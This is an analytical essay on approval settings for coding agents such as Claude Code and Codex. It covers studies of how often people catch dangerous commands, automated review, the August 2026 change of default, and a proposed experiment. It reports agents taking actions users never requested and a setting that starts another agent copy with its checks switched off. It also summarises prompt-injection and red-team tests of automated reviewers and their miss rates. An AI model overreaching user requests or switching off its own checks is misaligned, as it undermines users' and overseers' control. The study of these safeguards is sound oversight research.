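Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed before starting work, so they were clearly willing to refuse the agent. Comparing plans with commands helps only a little, though, because rejecting a plan is an ordinary way to ask for a different approach. Once a user has agreed to a plan, most of the commands needed to carry it out should be acceptable.

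### How often do people catch a dangerous command?

Planting a command that nobody should approve is a better test of attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

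The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated review blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only 6 that the review had allowed, and both missed the remaining 110.

Testers also seemed to get worse at catching dangerous commands during a session, blocking about 17% early on and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. If the vendor chose at random when each dangerous command appeared, this is good evidence that a long run of harmless prompts makes people less attentive. If not, the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, perhaps because they had been clicking faster from the start.

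The low rate may not carry over to real work. Testers had no code or customers of their own to protect, and they could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment would do much damage. They may also have wanted to finish and collect their pay. Anthropic doesn't report how often they refused harmless commands, which would help show whether they were reading the commands at all. If they refused about 3%, as Claude Code users do, 13.6% would mean that a few of them noticed the danger.

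Anthropic also has an interest in the result. It published the study to justify making automated review the default, and its case is stronger the worse people are at approving commands. Anthropic was more guarded in its earlier engineering post, where it reported that automated review had missed 17% of a small set of real actions that went beyond what users wanted. It also said that switching to automated review is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

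Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. These harmful actions occurred even though people had their own work at stake. But users had chosen their own modes and tasks, a model graded the harm, and the flagged sessions may not be typical.

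An outside experiment also found that people approve actions they shouldn't. Salerno and colleagues cite a study by Ting Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. In most cases where the agent overreached, a human had explicitly approved the action. Participants could set standing rules in advance, but they set most of these rules to have the agent ask, which postponed the decision until the moment when they were least likely to make it well.

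### Which defaults do developers say they change?

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. They recruited mostly through LinkedIn and Prolific, a site for finding research participants, and discarded almost two thirds of the 583 submissions, mainly because people had answered implausibly fast. Half of the 203 used agents every day, and 79% used Claude Code.

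Only 27% usually kept the tool's default model. Most matched the model to the difficulty of the task, and 41% used different models at different stages of a job. Developers have reason to pay attention to this default, since a weaker model produces worse code and a stronger one uses up the budget faster. Only 9% said that costs and usage limits didn't affect how they used agents. Similarly, people using server software more often changed settings whose effects they could see.

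Wu and colleagues asked developers how often they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review, and 64% said they often did so for at least one type. The share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected services, so developers reviewed some types more closely than others.

Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Developers may review code more carefully than commands because code stays in the project, where they can check it at any time, while a command needs a decision in the middle of other work and may leave no trace in the code.

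Developers who inspected the exact code changes were an exception. They less often allowed four of the more sensitive types of action, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that seeing the changes gives people something concrete to check.

Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The second group had only 46 people, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

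Wu and colleagues found that the odds of approving without close review were 2.8 times as high among people aware of incidents (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 5.8), after adjusting for how often and how long they had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more actions. The result does not show that learning about an incident makes developers careless. People who approve carelessly may run into more problems and learn about them first-hand, or some respondents may tend to tick more boxes. The finding is consistent with the evidence on physicians, who followed the default quantity for opioids despite knowing the dangers.

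For six of the seven action types, the 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved actions without close review more often than other developers did. They may have had other protections, such as a sandbox or a second reviewer, but Wu and colleagues found no link between concern about risks and use of safeguards across the whole sample.

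The survey measured habits more than settings. Wu and colleagues didn't ask about allow-rules, so a developer with many narrow rules and a developer who clicks through every prompt could give the same answers. They also point out that approving a familiar, low-risk action without close review can be reasonable.

### Limits that developers set in advance

Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners decide which permission requests to read partly by the type of request. Of the 107 who answered the permission questions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. But 76.6% looked more closely when an agent asked to write, delete or gain extra privileges. More than half said they would never give an agent full administrative control of a machine, and 61.7% would never give it access to sensitive data.

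Developers can set some of these limits before the agent starts. About half of the respondents (50.5%) said they did this, for example with configuration files or "skills", which are reusable instructions for an agent. One interviewee described directories the agent couldn't touch and commands it couldn't run. If the software enforces these limits, they still work when the developer has stopped reading approval prompts. An instruction to leave a folder alone works only if the agent follows it.

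Some developers inherit these limits from other people. Salerno and colleagues cite research by Gao and others on skills stored in software projects, which found that people commonly copied skills from elsewhere and adapted the working instructions, but mostly left the constraints on the agent's behaviour unchanged. Like the copied code in the cryptography studies, these constraints work much like defaults, even though the agent's maker didn't set them.

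### Sessions used and programming skill

The number of sessions a person has had measures task experience, not programming skill. The February study would class an engineer with twenty years in the profession as a new user on their first day with Claude Code. It would class a hobbyist who can't read a shell command as experienced if they had run hundreds of sessions over a few months.

The surveys asked about experience but don't report comparing people by skill. The largest group in Wu and colleagues' survey had three to five years of programming experience, but the paper gives no results on approvals by years of programming. More than 40% of Salerno and colleagues' respondents had worked in IT for over ten years, but the paper doesn't show whether they read prompts more carefully than newcomers. Anthropic doesn't break down its testers by experience either.

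Skill may affect how much autonomy developers give coding agents. Wu and colleagues asked developers to rate the autonomy they gave agents in each of 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Consistent differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in these ratings, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Some developers are evidently more permissive than others across much of their work. Skill could be part of the reason, but so could tolerance for risk or an employer's rules.

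Earlier studies offer mixed hints. Wu and colleagues cite a survey of 448 Microsoft developers by Choudhuri and others, in which people with more experience of AI were willing to accept more autonomy. The survey did not ask what they had set, and experience with AI is different from experience in software development. Wu and colleagues also cite Huang and others, who found that experienced developers plan with agents and supervise them closely. Anthropic's February study cites Sarkar's finding that experienced developers are more likely to accept agent-written code. A developer could do all of these things, for instance by planning closely with the agent and then accepting most of its code.

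Anthropic's analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions is the closest thing to a large study of skill. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task from novice to expert, based on how precise their instructions were, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. A senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar programming language would count as a beginner. This rating is a closer measure of domain knowledge than a count of sessions.

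An expert's prompt typically set off about 12 actions, more than double the 5 or so set off by a novice's. Much of that gap seems to reflect other differences between the sessions. After Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step up the five-point expertise scale went with 9% more actions, or about 41% more over the four steps from novice to expert.

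The analysis doesn't report approval settings by expertise. An expert who sets off 12 actions with one instruction may have turned off approval prompts, or may have read and approved every command.

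## What does default research predict for agent approval settings?

An approval prompt takes up an engineer's time every day, while the accident it guards against may never happen. The switching model from the first section therefore predicts that engineers of any skill level will switch away from a default that keeps prompting them and stay with one that doesn't. There is good evidence that frequent users switch away from the prompts. No one has tested whether they stay with a default that prompts them less, but Anthropic made such a test possible in August 2026, when it stopped prompting many users by default.

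### What the prompts cost

Suppose an engineer sees 60 approval prompts a day and spends five seconds on each. That comes to five minutes a day, or about 18 hours over a working year. If changing the setting to remove the prompts takes one minute, the engineer recovers that minute after 12 skipped prompts. Someone who uses the agent once a week and sees ten prompts each time doesn't recover it until the second week, and may never bother to change the setting.

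The table uses invented numbers to apply the switching model to daily and occasional users. When prompts are on by default, everyone notices them, and 80% of daily users and 20% of occasional users think turning them off is worth the trouble. When prompts are off by default, half of each group notice, and a tenth of those want prompts enough to turn them on, so 5% of each group change the setting.

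| | Work without prompts when prompts are the default | Work without prompts when no prompts is the default | Default effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily users | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| Occasional users | 20% | 95% | 75 points |

The default effect is five times as large among occasional users as among daily users, but the daily users know no more about security. They also lack firm and varied views about risk. People with such views would leave either default when it didn't suit them, but nearly all the daily users keep the permissive one.

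### What an accident costs

Suppose the agent runs with no checks, and each session has a 1-in-10,000 chance of an accident that takes ten hours to repair. Ten hours is 36,000 seconds, so the expected loss is 3.6 seconds a session. At five sessions a day, that is 18 seconds a day, compared with 300 seconds for the prompts.

Prompts would prevent only some of these accidents. If engineers caught dangerous commands as rarely as the testers in Anthropic's trial did (13.6% of the time), five minutes of clicking a day would save them about two and a half seconds. For the prompts to save as much time as they take, the average accident would have to waste about 1,200 hours of work. If engineers caught every dangerous command, that figure would fall to about 170 hours. Deleting a company's production database could easily waste that much work, but losing an afternoon's changes to a test project would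 not.

The accident rate is invented, and Anthropic's figures on harmful actions can't replace it because they cover only sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The calculation also doesn't account for the fact that an engineer personally saves the five minutes, while much of the damage from a serious accident falls on the employer and its customers.

The engineer would learn little from experience about a risk this rare. At five sessions a day, an accident would happen about once in nine working years, and roughly nine engineers in ten would get through a year without one. Each month without an accident would make the permissive setting look safer, whether or not it was.

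### Four predictions

| Prediction | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Experienced engineers leave a default that interrupts them | Supported for frequent users, untested for skilled ones |
| They keep a permissive default that doesn't interrupt them | Untested for coding agents |
| They leave detailed rules as shipped | Contradicted for rules that remove prompts, weakly supported for rules that restrict the agent |
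| Knowing about the risks doesn't by itself make them check more | Supported, but only by correlations |

Usage data from Claude Code support the first prediction for frequent users, although people who dislike prompts may have stopped using the product. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, provide some evidence from presumably skilled users, people inside OpenAI who used its coding agent, Codex. A "sizable minority" had a rule allowing every command that began with "python". One person's settings always allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its checks switched off. Ignorance of software is unlikely to explain these settings at a company that builds such agents, but the post doesn't give the exact share of users who had the "python" rule and has no less skilled group for comparison.

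The best support for the second prediction comes from GitHub workflows rather than coding agents. Most workflows kept the default permissions for their access tokens, which caused no visible trouble. The comparison is only suggestive, because a coding agent's work appears on the screen and gives its user more reminders.

The third prediction is wrong as stated, because about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written an allow-rule by June 2026. Those rules remove prompts, and under the model that immediate reward can explain why people made the effort. A rule that restricts the agent brings no such reward. Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners and found that 56.1% wanted finer control over what agents could do. One wanted to confine agents to chosen folders and tools to avoid watching them constantly. About half said they already set limits in advance. But those limits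 were self-reported, and people who copy ready-made instructions for agents mostly leave the constraints unchanged.

The main evidence on the fourth prediction is the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which developers who knew of incidents were more likely to approve actions without close review. Developers do respond to risk in the specific request they are reviewing. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, most respondents looked more closely at requests to write or delete, and 30.8% were more careful at work than on personal projects. But general awareness may fade under pressure. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something said, "I'm not going to read anything." A better test would be to tell a random half of a group about a real incident and then compare how many harmful requests each half refused.

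### The default change of August 2026

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes automated review at launch as a research preview that developers had to enable with a typed command before they could select it. On 14 August 2026, automated review became the default for new sessions on three paid plans: Pro and Max, which individuals buy, and Team.

| User | Starting mode after 14 August | Starting mode by November |
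|---|---|---|
| Pro, Max or Team, no saved default | Automated review | Automated review |
| Pro, Max or Team, own default saved | The saved mode | The saved mode |
| Team, default set by an administrator | The administrator's choice | The administrator's choice |
| Enterprise or API, no saved default | Manual approval | Automated review |

Some people with a saved default were asked whether they wanted to switch, and kept their setting if they declined. The September version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* still listed manual approval as the starting mode for Enterprise plans, API accounts and people who reached Claude through a cloud provider. By November, Anthropic had made automated review the starting mode on every plan and provider for people with version 2.1.283 or later. Organisations that Anthropic has configured for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, are an exception and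 still start with manual approval.

The change also spread beyond Claude Code. On 22 October, Anthropic said automated review would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. It promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default for their organisations.

Neither the announcement nor the October update reports how many people switched back to manual approval. That number would be the most direct evidence on the second prediction, because if experienced engineers had deliberately chosen their approval settings, some should have switched back.

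Anthropic could learn more by comparing people who signed up in mid-July, whose default was manual approval for their first four weeks, with people who signed up in mid-August, who started with automated review. The difference between the two groups in the share using automated review after four weeks would estimate the effect of the default. Enterprise users, whose default had not yet changed, would show whether automated review was becoming more popular anyway. Anthropic could then repeat the comparison for skilled and less skilled programmers.

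Several features of the change would complicate the result:

- The quiet default wasn't completely silent, because Claude Code displayed a notice the first time it started someone in automated review.
- Anthropic stopped charging users on these plans for the extra computation a week before the change, and published evidence that automated review was safer. People may have stayed because of the price or the advice.
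- Switching was easier in one direction. Someone on manual approval can now accept an offer to "switch to auto mode" in the prompt for a shell command. Someone in automated review can return to manual approval by pressing Shift+Tab once, but the change lasts only for that session unless they also edit a settings file.
- Some people switched by accident. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* lists fixes for two faults that let a stray press of Enter accept the offer to make automated review the default.

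Anthropic moved only people who had never saved a default. Those with the firmest views had often saved one already and so were not moved. A low rate of switching back would therefore overstate how readily engineers in general accept a default.

Not everyone ended up with a more permissive setting. Automated review suspends allow-rules broad enough to run any code, such as one that allows Python programs. Engineers who relied on such a rule faced more checks after the change, even though they no longer saw prompts.

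### Where other agents start

Codex is designed to interrupt its users less. According to Trębacz and colleagues, it still worked in a sandbox by default in April 2026, and users could choose automated review instead.

OpenAI's snapshot of Codex use inside the company shows how much a sandbox reduces approval prompts. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 would have needed a person's approval. With automated review, the agent stopped to ask a person only three times. At these rates, an engineer whose agent takes 200 actions a day would see about 14 prompts a day under the default, taking just over a minute in total to answer, and about one prompt every 17 working days under automated review. The ratios depend on the work and the sandbox, and OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative, but they suggest that fewer people will switch away from Codex's default than switched away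 from Claude Code's old one.

GitHub Copilot and Cursor, two other popular coding tools, also apply some of their controls to finished code. Salerno and colleagues report that GitHub's coding agent can push code to its own branch but not directly to a project's default branch. Copilot's command-line tool lets users approve an action once or grant broader permission for a session or longer.

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) examined documentation for Copilot's cloud agent, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin. Cursor describes a product that can approve code changes when their estimated risk falls below a threshold a person has set. Cursor's terms still make the user responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions. Someone who sets the threshold once and forgets it may therefore be responsible for approvals they never considered.

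Farrag and Saber focus on reviewing and merging code, and Salerno and colleagues mention Copilot only in passing. Neither paper establishes whether a new Copilot or Cursor user sees a prompt before each command. Even careful readers may struggle to find such defaults. Farrag and Saber identified 15 mechanisms that force a check on an agent's work, and the vendors stated the default for only six.

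### Trust or impatience?

Engineers may switch off prompts because they have come to trust the agent. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.0% of respondents were more willing to approve requests from a tool or maker they trusted, through their own use or its reputation, and 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely once it had proved reliable. A sensible manager treats a new employee the same way. Growing trust could explain the rise in auto-approval even if engineers are not impatient with the prompts.

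There is also evidence for impatience. In the same survey, 42.1% said they sometimes skipped or cut short their reading of the agent's reasoning because they were short of time, tired or overloaded with information. Salerno and colleagues warn toolmakers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference, because people may approve from habit or to meet a deadline.

The high approval rate for Claude Code's prompts doesn't establish whether users approve them out of boredom. OpenAI's automated reviewer, which can't get bored, approved about 99% of the requests it received.

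Automated review may also be safer than the manual approval it replaces. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the company's trial, far more than the testers did. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked that reviewer with synthetic examples, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer stopped 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent did more than the user wanted.

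Another result Anthropic cites is weaker evidence. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models using automated review. But even with the checks bypassed, fewer than one attempt in 1,000 succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so there were almost no successful attacks for the review to prevent.

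The companies ran most of these tests themselves, on their own products. Both warn that automated review guarantees nothing, and Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. But for routine work, an engineer who keeps automated review may be making a good choice, just as a Swedish saver could have good reason to keep the cheap default fund.

In the switching model, trust and impatience both raise the gain from turning off approval prompts, so counting the engineers who do so can't distinguish the two motives, but the timing of their decisions might. If engineers switch because they trust the agent, they should loosen the setting after a run of successful tasks and tighten it after a bad mistake. If they switch because they are impatient, they should loosen it after a burst of prompts, regardless of the agent's record. Anthropic and OpenAI could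 look for both patterns in their logs.

A stronger test would change how often the same agent interrupts people. One group could answer 60 separate prompts a day, while another answers the same 60 requests in ten batches. If far fewer people in the second group switch off the prompts, impatience is a major cause, but if about as many do, trust becomes the better explanation.

### When people write their own rules

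Instead of choosing for people, a toolmaker could ask them to set rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people, none of whom worked in the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

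| How people controlled the agent | People | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved or refused every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model approved some actions and passed the rest to the person | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% |

Only the 35 people in the last group could set standing rules. They chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private data. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Most people therefore put off the decision until the agent interrupted them.

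People in this group often said yes when the agent asked for approval. The agent carried out 148 unrequested actions, 133 of which people had approved at a prompt. After adjustment, the group blocked a share of unrequested actions 20.1 percentage points lower than people who decided every action themselves (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The difference from the group with automated review was 14.5 points, but it wasn't statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons.

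Too many prompts can't easily explain this result, because the people who set rules saw fewer prompts than those who decided every action. The result also doesn't seem to come from which requests reached them. When the agent wanted to buy the lounge pass, 19 of the 31 people with an "ask" rule approved (61%), compared with 32% of those who decided every action. Even if the other four people in the group had all refused, the share would have been 54%. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan's experiment can't show why they approved more.

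The study has other limits. Nothing real was at stake. Yan also assigned some later participants to the rule-setting group without randomisation, although the result was similar when they were excluded. Engineers might write better rules, since they know more about what an agent's commands can do.

Still, the study suggests a problem with active choice. "Ask" brings back the interruptions that many engineers later try to escape, even though it looks like a cautious middle option. In the private-data category, "never" would have blocked every unrequested action without stopping anything the user needed, yet 23 of the 35 people chose "ask" without knowing what requests were coming. Yan proposes showing people examples of the actions that would trigger a prompt and estimating how often they would have to decide. An engineer told to expect 60 prompts a day could make a more realistic choice at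 the start.

### When an employer decides

Employers can let engineers choose their own approval settings or take that choice away. In Claude Code, an administrator can set the starting mode, but users can still change it. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that teams can also store permission settings with their code, so everyone on a project receives them. Since 31 October, settings that Team and Enterprise administrators distribute through Anthropic have taken effect without each user's approval.

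*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes stricter limits on the company's own staff. Administrators require Codex to stay inside its sandbox, and users can't override this requirement. Because engineers can't change a locked setting, keeping it reveals nothing about their preferences or expertise. A researcher who counts them as accepting a default would overestimate the default's influence.

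An employer can also learn from accidents that an individual will probably never see. At the invented rate used earlier, 1,000 engineers each running five sessions a day would have an accident about every other day, compared with one in nine years for a single engineer. If someone collected the reports, the company would soon find out which commands cause damage and what repairs cost. It could then require approval only for those commands. OpenAI already tries different configurations on different teams. If it chose the teams at random, it could measure how each configuration affects accidents and working time.

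### An experiment that would settle the question

Existing experiments on agents mostly vary how people approve actions or what a prompt shows them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), for example, assigned 80 volunteers to four versions of an approval screen, and each volunteer made 12 decisions. Two of the versions showed the same facts arranged differently. A test of defaults would have to vary the starting setting and give people time to change it.

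For the experiment, researchers could recruit new users of one coding agent and first measure their skill by having them read a set of tasks and commands and decide which commands to approve. This would test whether they can recognise a dangerous command when they are paying attention. Researchers would also record years of programming and previous use of agents, because those measure different kinds of expertise.

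They would then randomly assign people to start with manual approval, automated review or an active choice between the two. Everyone would have the same agent, price and introductory message, and switching would be equally easy in both directions. The test would use automated review as the permissive option because it is safer than bypass mode, which would expose people's work to avoidable damage. Half of the manual group would see prompts one at a time and half would see them in batches, to separate impatience with prompts from trust in the agent.

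The main outcome would be the share of people using automated review after 12 weeks. Researchers would calculate the default effect separately for more and less skilled engineers, comparing people who use the agent about equally often. To learn whether engineers should keep the default, researchers should also plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands, with participants' consent, and count real accidents.

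The possible explanations predict different results:

| Main reason for switching | People who start with manual approval | People who start with automated review |
|---|---|---|
| Dislike of interruptions | Heavy users leave, whatever their skill, but fewer leave when prompts come in batches | Hardly anyone leaves |
| Firm views that come with skill | Skilled engineers who prefer automated review leave | Skilled engineers who prefer manual approval leave |
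| Trust in the agent | People leave after a run of good work | People leave after a serious mistake |

A study would need up to about 800 people in each combination of skill level and starting mode to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-percentage-point difference between the default effects for skilled and less skilled engineers. The total would be up to about 3,200 people for two defaults, or 4,800 if the study also included an active-choice group. The approval-screen study had 20 people per version, so splitting each group by skill would leave a margin of error of about 60 percentage points on that difference.

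Anthropic, OpenAI or GitHub could recruit thousands of engineers from among new customers who agree to take part and follow them for three months, which few universities could do. Because these companies benefit when people let agents work without interruption, they should publish the analysis plan in advance and give outside researchers the data.
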